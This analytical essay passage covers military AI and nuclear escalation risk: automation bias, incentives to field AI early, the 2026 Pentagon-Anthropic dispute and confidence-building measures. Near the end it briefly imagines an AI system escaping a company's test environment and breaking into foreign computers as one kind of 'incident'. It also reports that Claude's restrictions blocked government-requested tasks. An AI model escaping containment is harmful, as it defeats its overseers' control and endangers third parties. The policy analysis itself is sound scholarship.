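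AI could undermine that independence. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both systems, such as a flaw in the software that processes their data. The chance of a false alarm from both is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if they failed independently. A program that merges all the data into one confident assessment may therefore remove the protection that separate sensors provided. The satellite and radar reports should reach decision-makers separately, through software from different developers.

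Separate reports would also help against deliberate deception, because a hacker would find it harder to fool two unconnected warning systems than one. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) warns that a third party might use AI to corrupt warning data or spread false information, and so provoke a war between two nuclear powers. In 2016 a false news story about an Israeli nuclear threat led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too.

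The rule delays a response, because radar detects a missile later than a satellite does. A state with vulnerable forces may not think it can spare those minutes. The Soviet Union was badly placed to wait because it had no radars far enough forward. An enemy might also blind the satellites first, hoping that the rule would then prevent any response. A state can avoid this problem by applying the rule only to launches before impact. Once warheads have exploded on its territory, it no longer needs satellites to confirm that it is under attack.

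### Separate links and human control by law

Many states send nuclear and conventional orders through some of the same satellites, cables and command posts. Horowitz notes that this could put nuclear systems at risk in a purely conventional war. An enemy that wanted only to disrupt air operations might cut a link that also carries nuclear orders, and the victim might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Separate links make that mistake less likely and make it harder for unchecked output from fast software used in conventional operations to reach nuclear warning systems.

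Building separate networks for nuclear and conventional forces is expensive, and generals may also see a military disadvantage. An enemy that fears nuclear escalation may leave a shared satellite alone but could attack a purely conventional one with less hesitation. For a nuclear-armed state, lowering the chance of nuclear war by misunderstanding is probably worth losing some protection for its conventional forces. Separation reduces this risk only if rivals know which links serve which forces, so the state has to reveal something about its network.

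Governments can also write human control into law. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Such a law makes it harder for a future administration to quietly install an automatic trigger or threaten a rival with one. But a legislature can repeal it, and a president might ignore it. The usual wording also leaves a large gap, since the person who must approve a launch may still lack the time or information to refuse. Lawmakers could partly address this by requiring minimum decision times in exercises and regular tests of whether officers reject false alarms. Joint pledges of human control raise a further problem because other states may not believe them.

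### Do these restraints weaken deterrence?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically for a nuclear attack. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before a president could act. Automatic retaliation would remove that hope. On this view, rules that slow a launch or require human involvement make an attack more tempting.

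The weakness behind this argument is real, but automation is a poor remedy for it. American submarines would survive a decapitating strike, but the order to retaliate might not. Better-protected command links and advance instructions to surviving commanders can protect that order without letting a machine decide that an attack has happened. Perimeter's rockets also did this, if people controlled them. Russia has continued to invest in such protection. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Putin had told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, however advanced they already were.

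A dead hand also has to be extremely reliable to be worth having. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of firing by mistake, the chance over 30 years is about 3 per cent. Assuming a mistaken launch would be as disastrous as an enemy attack, the system is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. A country with secure submarines may already face a smaller risk than that, in which case even perfect deterrence could not justify the system. Soviet designers set a far stricter standard, wanting an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No one could show that a machine-learning system met that standard without real attacks to test it on.

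In the threshold model, the certainty of retaliation makes the rival less willing to strike first, and this is the only effect that advocates of a dead hand count. But the rival also has to fear a launch by mistake, so its p rises, and it rises fastest in a crisis, when the sensors have the most activity to misread.

Weaker states have a better case for automation. On the same assumptions, a government that put its yearly risk of a disarming attack at 1 per cent would be better off with a dead hand that reduced that risk by only a fifth. It would also lose more than the United States by promising to ride out an attack or to wait for a second sensor. This is why Horowitz expects the least secure nuclear powers to be the least willing to accept rules on human control. These states first need survivable forces and command links. Their stronger rivals can help by not threatening those forces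 and links. Such restraint may do more than any appeal to the dangers of AI to keep North Korea or Pakistan from giving machines a role in launch decisions.

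## Why do armed forces field AI before it is reliable?

The people who decide when to field a military AI system often gain from fielding it early, and others usually bear the harm if it fails. Suppose a programme manager gains 5 units from fielding a missile-warning system now instead of in a year. The system has a 5 per cent chance of failing badly. If it does, investigators have a one-in-five chance of tracing the failure to the manager, who would then lose 100 units. The manager's expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1 unit, which is less than the gain of 5, so the manager fields the system now.

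The state gains 10 from having the program a year earlier, but it would lose 1,000 in a bad failure. Its expected loss is 50, so it should wait. Even if investigators always found the person responsible, the manager's expected loss would rise only to 5, which equals the manager's reward for speed. Cutting that reward below 1 would lead the manager to wait, even without better investigations.

### Who gains and who pays

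Political leaders can announce a new system long before anyone knows whether it works. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to start fielding a defence against long-range missiles by 2004. The first interceptors were in silos in 2004, but the test interceptors failed to launch in the next two flight tests. Supporters argued that a partial defence was better than none. That argument doesn't apply to missile-warning software, because a false alarm could do more harm than having no software.

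Armed services compete for money, and the budget of a system already in use is easier to defend than that of one still in testing. Programme managers also tend to leave before the results are known. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2008 that managers of major weapons programmes stayed an average of about 17 months during development, which took about 37 months.

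Suppliers want to be first because software is hard to remove once a force has built it into its systems. The Pentagon planned to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, by the end of August 2026. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing a BBC story, reports that it took longer because Claude was in so many systems.

Commanders at war have the strongest reason to field AI early, since their soldiers may die while engineers keep testing. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that time pressure and scarce resources can push forces to deploy hastily. They call this plausible but highly conditional on how much speed a force gives up for safety and how much it values predictable systems. Commanders at war also find faults quickly. They will fix or discard a drone that misses its target ten times in a week, whereas a nuclear warning program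 may never face a real attack that would expose its faults.

### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

The AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, shows how leaders can strengthen these incentives. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

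Seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single accountable leader, had six months to produce a first demonstration and must report monthly on how fast they deploy. The Pentagon wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and this is a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

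The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth has said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In the opening example, these rules would increase what the manager gains by fielding early and leave the expected loss about the same.

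There is a reasonable case for the strategy. Much military AI helps with office work or planning, where users can report a fault within days and get a better version. Relying on old software has drawbacks too, and the tests that Congress requires still apply. But the same pressure for speed applies to tools whose failures would do very different amounts of harm. One of the seven projects covers everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

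The 30-day target is the hardest part to reconcile with reliability. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic has to train a new Claude model to replace a deployed one, rather than updating it like ordinary software, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each replacement. Testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. They would have to repeat most of that work for every new model.

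### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether a supplier could limit how the armed forces used its software. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

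Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also believed that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. He also feared that a hostile supplier might alter or disable the model during a war. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

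On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a category Congress had created for sabotage by adversaries. Three days earlier he had also threatened nearly the opposite, which was to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

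Two courts then reached different conclusions. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. It found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the Pentagon had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, applying a different law, upheld the label by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's security concern. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, and said that the president and the secretary must balance the risks.

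On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree. The Pentagon's technology chief had already confirmed in September that 90 per cent of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and expanded its work with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

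Anthropic and the Pentagon were both worried about reliability. Anthropic thought its model might make a deadly mistake, while the Pentagon thought Anthropic might interfere when troops depended on the model. At a hearing in May, one of the judges who later sided with the Pentagon said that Claude was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason for caution, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

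Other suppliers may learn from the outcome to accept "any lawful use" and say less about what their models do badly. Anthropic has argued similarly in court that American companies now risk punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The financial lesson is less clear, because the court noted evidence in an earlier order in the appeals case that refusing had also benefited Anthropic commercially, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

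### China and Russia

Outsiders know much less about these pressures in China. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, and found defence experts who doubted that their country's forces had the technology to use AI well. These articles don't show how procurement officials behave. The Communist Party has expelled two former defence ministers for corruption, including one who had run weapons procurement. Officials who take bribes have a reason to accept poor equipment, but the public accusations don't concern AI.

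Overconfidence may also work differently in China. Horowitz cites studies in which overconfidence made Chinese firms more likely to invest in new technology, but only if the firms were high-tech and not controlled by the state. China's largest arms makers are state-owned, so the effect may not extend to them.

Russia may have adopted the Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, before it was reliable. In 2018 an officer from a defence ministry research institute reported that the vehicle had repeatedly lost contact with its operators in Syria, and Russia announced its adoption a few months later. The Uran-9 was mostly remote-controlled, so this is evidence of haste in fielding robots generally rather than AI in particular. The evidence also rests heavily on one officer's account and gives little indication of who pushed for the decision or why.

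### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Even a force with no reason to hurry may misjudge when a system is ready. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes three stages in how people's trust in a technology compares with its performance. At first, they expect too much of it and may accept its errors, and automation bias is most dangerous at this stage. Disappointments or accidents then lead to a "trust gap", in which people trust the technology too little even as it improves. With enough experience they reach calibration, where their trust roughly matches its performance.

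The American Civil War provides an example of the second stage. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, which probably made the army less effective. A trust gap in missile warning could lead officers to ignore a program that had correctly identified a false alarm. But Horowitz thinks a small trust gap might be useful there as a hedge against automation bias.

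The three stages are a conceptual model, and some technologies skip the early hype. People also learn at different speeds, so a general may be in the first stage while the engineers are in the third. Replacing models quickly could make calibration harder still, because an operator who has spent months learning when one model goes wrong may have to start again with the next, which could make different mistakes.

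### The evidence on automation bias

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured how much people rely on an imperfect aid. Students watched several gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed attention, and the gauges were always right. When the computer missed an event, the students using it noticed it only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. When the computer recommended the wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

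A later experiment by Skitka's group found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Armed forces that rely on a second officer to catch the first one's mistakes should take this result seriously, although the participants were students in a simulator, with less training than missile-warning crews and far less at stake.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a more military task, judging whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then saw a recommendation labelled as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. The participants were members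 of the public, so the result is better evidence about new recruits or politicians than about experienced operators.

Such errors have killed people in war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado, which the system had mistaken for a missile, and an American F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust its software.

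Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so the Patriots destroyed roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. They also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. A system can therefore classify nearly every aircraft correctly and still make disastrous mistakes, because so few of the aircraft are hostile. The imbalance is even greater for nuclear warning systems, which monitor thousands of harmless events and may never encounter a real attack. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the Patriot incidents, wrote that operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem before the war.

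### Are armed forces too cautious?

Horowitz argues that armed forces want weapons that work, and this can make them slow to adopt AI. He points out that the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems has been a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Michael has complained that the Pentagon has historically used too little AI. Caution can also lead to deaths, since tired or badly trained people make errors that software might prevent.

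This is a strong objection to the idea that armed forces will carelessly automate nuclear launch, but it is weaker where a force can't tell whether its weapon works. The US Navy wanted working torpedoes in 1941, but it had hardly tested its Mark 14 torpedo under realistic conditions, partly to save money and partly to protect a secret detonator. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode. When submarine captains complained, the bureau responsible for the torpedo blamed the crews, and the navy took nearly two years of war to fix the main faults.

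Nuclear warning software is more like the Mark 14 torpedo than a rifle, because it is secret and the attack it is built to detect almost never happens. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious reliability problems. A force could adopt software for supply depots too slowly while rushing to adopt the software a president relies on to know whether missiles are coming.

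### Testers who can say no

Testers can delay a system without damaging their own careers if they don't answer to the people whose deadline is at stake. The best precedent is the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Before a submarine may dive, it now needs certification that it can keep water out and recover from flooding. The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion*, which did not have that certification. Better designs and training may explain some of the improvement.

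Testing can also save money. The Pentagon canceled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in 1985 because of poor results in operational tests, after spending about $1.8 billion on it. But managers can avoid a test by calling a fielded system a prototype, and leaders can weaken the testers. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office cut by about half. Congress could protect the most important tests by writing them into law, because the new waiver board can set aside only requirements that are not in law. It would be enough to cover software that classifies a missile attack, ranks a leader's options or carries nuclear orders.

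### Paying for reliability

Managers and suppliers would have less reason to rush if they received part of their money only after a system had passed its tests and worked for a year in service. The 2026 strategy mostly rewards usage and mission impact. Usage is a poor measure of reliability because people may like a program that gives quick, confident answers, even if they are often wrong.

Earlier attempts to pay for performance have disappointed. The GAO found in 2005 that the Pentagon had paid an estimated $8 billion in award fees with little regard to whether programmes met their goals. Officials found reasons to pay because withholding a fee meant admitting that their own programme was in trouble. An outside tester should therefore decide whether a system has passed, and keep some test scenarios secret so that suppliers can't tune their software to them.

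Contract terms can change a supplier's incentives more directly. A contract could allow a use only after the model met a stated error rate in government tests. Neither the Pentagon's "any lawful use" nor Anthropic's list of prohibited uses specified such a test. The contract could also require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses and protect it from retaliation for doing so. The Pentagon would keep the final decision, and the supplier would have less reason to hide problems.

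Such terms are hard to enforce. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits and could not see how the Pentagon used its model. Making suppliers pay for failures may not help much either. Congress required warranties on major weapons in the 1980s but repealed the rule in 1997, after the GAO found that the Pentagon recovered only a small fraction of what the warranties cost. A supplier can add the price of a warranty to its bid, or argue that the operators misused the system.

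### Reporting mistakes and training operators

Operators who fear punishment will hide near misses. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. A crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier and reported it, but that airline warned only its own pilots. The US government responded in 1976 with a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected well over a million reports, although it is hard to say how many accidents it has prevented.

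A military version would make it less risky for operators and junior engineers to report problems honestly. Commanders could undermine it by classifying reports so highly that other units never see them, or by quietly punishing people who file too many. An office outside the chain of command should therefore receive the reports. It could share the technical lessons with every unit that uses the same model, leaving out the names and the operation.

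Training makes it somewhat less likely that a software error becomes a disaster. In the experiment with two-person crews, instruction about automation bias reduced how often people followed bad advice, but it did not help them notice events the computer had missed. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that a short introduction to AI could do harm if it gives people just enough knowledge to become overconfident.

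Practice with deliberate errors may work better than lectures. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to keep screeners alert. Warning crews could train with a program that sometimes gives wrong answers, and pass only if they catch them. They would have to train on a separate network, because in November 1979 exercise data made screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, show a large Soviet missile attack. Units could undermine this training by telling crews when to expect an error.

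### Answering to Congress and to a named official

Requiring reports to legislators makes it politically riskier to field AI hastily. American law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress each year which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Software that only advises a commander does not count as such a weapon, though it may matter more for nuclear risk. Officials can also meet a reporting duty without providing much information. Before labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, Hegseth had to determine that milder measures were not reasonably available and explain the decision to congressional committees. The district court found that his letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered.

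Legislators would learn more from a small, fixed set of figures that inspectors can verify, such as the number of false alarms, the number of waived tests and the share of serious faults still open after six months. In June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began following up on earlier AI recommendations (DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026)). Much of this information would have to stay classified, so the committees could put pressure on the Pentagon but could do little to reassure a foreign rival.

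Naming the person responsible for a failure makes it more likely that whoever made a bad decision will face consequences. Skitka's group found that students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. But the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. The leaders of the Pentagon's seven projects are accountable for aggressive timelines and measurable outcomes, which may push them to take more risks.

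The director of the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme normally serves for eight years and oversees reactors from design to disposal, so a director who approves a shortcut will probably still be in the job when it causes trouble. The navy says the programme has never had a reactor accident.

Officials could evade the rule by blaming the operator on duty or by spreading approval across a committee. Harsh penalties could also lead people to hide faults, which confidential reporting is meant to prevent. A force can reduce this conflict between penalties and reporting by protecting anyone who reports a fault and holding one senior official responsible for the decision to field the system. For nuclear warning software, that official should stay in the post for years after the system enters service.

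## Can hotlines, notifications and shared rules make restraint safer?

A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information, a notification or a rule of conduct meant to prevent war by mistake. It usually changes what a rival knows about a state's weapons or how their crews behave, rather than the weapons themselves. A state that tests its warning software carefully is less likely to attack by mistake, but its rival can't see the tests, so the rival's estimate of the chance of attack (p in the threshold model) may stay high.

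During the Cuban missile crisis, one message from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. Washington and Moscow set up a teleprinter hotline in June 1963. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft carriers launched planes to help it. Soviet ships were watching the carriers, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why.

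His message gave Soviet leaders a reason to think an attack was less likely, by offering an innocent explanation that they could compare with what their own ships saw. A working hotline also gives leaders a reason to wait when something alarming happens, because an explanation may be coming.

### Four types of measure

Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss these measures in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), using Marie-France Desjardins's four types. The table adds an example of each type and a possible version for military AI.

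| Type | Earlier example | Possible version for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing and communication | The 1963 hotline | Telling a rival before drones enter disputed waters |
| Inspections and observers | Foreign observers at large European exercises in the late 1980s | Inviting a rival's officers to watch a trial of an uncrewed ship |
| "Rules of the road" for military operations | The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | A rule that drones keep clear of ships with crews |
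| Limits on readiness and operations | A 1992 limit on how often European states could hold very large exercises | Keeping autonomous systems out of an agreed area |

Limits on operations lower p the most because they take away some of a state's ability to attack by surprise, which is also why armed forces like them least. Observers are less useful for monitoring software than they were for monitoring tanks. An officer who watches a drone behave well one day learns little about how it will behave the next, because its owner may have installed a new program.

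Even when a measure fails to prevent a clash, it can limit the damage. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Himalayas in 2020 despite several border agreements, and at least 24 men died. But both sides generally avoided using firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required, and CNAS thinks these norms probably kept the death toll down.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. A captain had no reliable way to tell harassment from the start of an attack.

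The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. The agreement required ships to keep clear of the other navy's formations, and a ship following another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They used agreed signals to announce manoeuvres and to warn that submarines were exercising nearby. Each government gave notice, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft.

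The agreement had no inspectors or penalties. Naval attachés exchanged reports of collisions and other incidents, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. A captain who aimed his guns at an American ship might force his admirals to explain his conduct to the Americans. Since each navy wanted the other to behave well the following year, both had some reason to discipline their captains.

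Dangerous encounters seem to have become rarer. In a 1985 study of the agreement, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones reported more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones in the year to June 1983, even though the Soviet navy was sailing further and more often by then. But the US Navy did the counting, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of incident. Better relations between the two governments for much of the 1970s may also have contributed to the fall. CNAS refers only to the agreement's "perceived success". The best sign of its value may be that the two navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts had stopped.

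In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right to pass through waters that the Soviet Union claimed, and the Soviets wanted them out. Rules about safe seamanship could not settle which country's rules governed passage there.

The United States and China have a similar problem. They signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and a memorandum on safe encounters in 2014, yet CNAS notes that incidents at sea and in the air have continued. China objects to American surveillance near its coast, and some of its pilots and captains come dangerously close to American aircraft and ships to discourage it. An agreement can prevent collisions that neither government wants, but it does much less about risks that one of them takes on purpose.

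### Rules for autonomous systems

Drones make it harder to tell an accident from an attack. If a crewed ship opens fire, the other side can at least assume that somebody on board chose to. An autonomous ship may have fired on the orders of a president or a local commander, or because its program reacted to something its designers never considered. Its owner may also be unable to stop it, since one reason to make a drone autonomous is to let it work without a radio link. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because news of it had not reached them.

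Horowitz and Scharre therefore propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for drones at sea and in the air. States would tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, follow common rules when their drones met other forces, and use a military channel, perhaps including a hotline, to deal with incidents as they happened. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that Washington and Beijing could build on their existing talks about maritime incidents. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, also argued in 2020 for measures covering military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

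The best rules would be ones that states gain little by breaking. CNAS gives the example of the ban on refusing to take prisoners, since an army that kills prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. For drones, each state could announce that its systems will fire only if fired upon. If every state followed this rule, no drone would fire first. The rule is less attractive for small drones, because a rival could surround or capture one without firing. In December 2016, a Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, and China returned it five days later.

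States could also mark their drones with lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous each one is. But a drone may switch between levels of autonomy, and a false or misunderstood marking could be more dangerous than none. Keeping drones out of certain areas would be clearer. Governments may resist this in disputed waters, where it matters most, because withdrawing can look like giving up a claim.

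Rules can fail when following them is too risky. Prize law had long governed how warships stopped and captured merchant ships, but in the First World War submarines could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule that made drones easy to destroy would probably fail for the same reason.

### A drone collision, with and without an agreement

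Suppose that, during a tense week, an underwater drone hits a frigate guarding its country's missile submarines. The frigate's government must judge whether the drone had strayed off course or was hunting the submarines to prepare for an attack.

Before the collision, the government thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the drone's owner was preparing to attack. It gives such a collision a 40 per cent chance of happening if an attack is coming, because drones hunting submarines would pass close to their escorts, and a 10 per cent chance if no attack is coming. Its estimate of p therefore rises to

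(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.31

If no agreement exists, nobody has promised to call, so the owner's silence is weak evidence and p stays at 0.31. That is above the threshold of 0.20 in the earlier counterforce example, where f was 10 and a was 40, so a government with those payoffs would attack.

Now suppose an agreement requires the owner to call within an hour and withdraw its other drones from the area. An innocent owner does both 80 per cent of the time, but one planning an attack does so only 10 per cent of the time, because it needs the drones.

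| What the frigate's government sees | Its estimate of p |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual yet | 10% |
| A collision, with no agreement | 31% |
| A collision, then a call and a withdrawal | 5% |
| A collision, then no response despite the agreement | 67% |

With the agreement, the government does better to wait an hour before deciding whether to attack. Attacking at once gains it 5.4 on average compared with doing nothing, while waiting and attacking only if the owner fails to respond gains 9.7, as long as no attack arrives in the meantime. Waiting is still better unless the government thinks a planned attack has more than about a 39 per cent chance of coming within that hour. If it fears losing its forces that quickly, it may attack despite having a hotline.

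In this example, the chance that the government attacks an innocent rival falls from 69 per cent to 14 per cent. But with a calmer government, an unreliable hotline can be more dangerous than none. A government with a threshold of 0.5 would not attack after the collision alone, but it would if the owner then broke its promise to respond. If innocent owners responded 99 per cent of the time instead of 80, the chance of attacking one would drop below 1 per cent.

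A real incident in March 2023 had some of these features. The United States said a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, forcing it to bring the drone down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke the next day, and the Pentagon released the drone's video the day after that. Neither side escalated. Nobody had died, and the drone's remote crew could say what it had been doing. The owner of a fully autonomous drone might be less sure what it had been doing.

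### Pledges of human control

States can also promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States pledged to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ...". In May 2024 an American arms-control official publicly invited Russia and China to make a similar statement.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Horowitz argues that this shows even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war.

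The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge, and neither defines human control. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas in 2022 the three Western powers also promised human involvement in "informing" that decision. An automated warning of incoming missiles that reached a president with no time for anyone to check it might be compatible with the Lima statement but would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 pledge.

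Russia has not joined the 2022 pledge. In talks on autonomous weapons, it has accepted that people should keep control but argued that each state should decide what form that control takes. Its joint declaration with China and the United States in November 2026 left AI out. Russia's systems also cause the most concern about automation, so its absence weakens the pledges more than a smaller nuclear power's would.

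A state that already intends to keep a pledge gives up little by signing it, so the pledge is easy to sign but weak evidence of the state's intentions. An insecure government that wants an automatic launch system can refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. CNAS considers the harm from being cheated fairly small, because a state that wants people in charge of its weapons has reasons to keep them there whatever its rivals do. But it also notes that a government that gave up automatic retaliation might be more tempted to strike first, before an attack could kill its leaders.

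These pledges may have more effect at home than abroad. An official who opposes an automated launch system can point to what the president promised in public. But the promise stops having any effect, at home or abroad, if the government is plainly breaking it.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest a more specific commitment to keep people on board any submarine, fighter or bomber that carries nuclear weapons. They knew of no nuclear-armed state that had deployed an uncrewed one, so states would give up little by accepting the ban now. It would apply to vehicles meant to return. Russia's Poseidon drone, which Horowitz describes as more of a torpedo than a platform, might not be covered.

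### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments went beyond statements of principle when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two sides also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November.

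China's account matches on these points. Xinhua's summary of the summit lists both the dialogue and the incident channel, though it uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. It also says the two armed forces agreed to soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese statement as giving few details.

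Neither government's published summary defines "incident". The word might cover an AI system that escapes from a company's test environment and breaks into foreign computers, a cyberattack by criminals, or a naval drone that rams a frigate. Different people would need to answer the call in each case. A technology official who could explain the escaped program might know nothing about the drone. The planned military memorandum would suit the collision better, but the governments have only agreed to sign it soon, so it does not yet provide a working procedure.

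The AI channel also seems to have moved slowly. On 11 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still saying he hoped the two countries would build a channel for reporting risks and exchange standards for testing large models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response.

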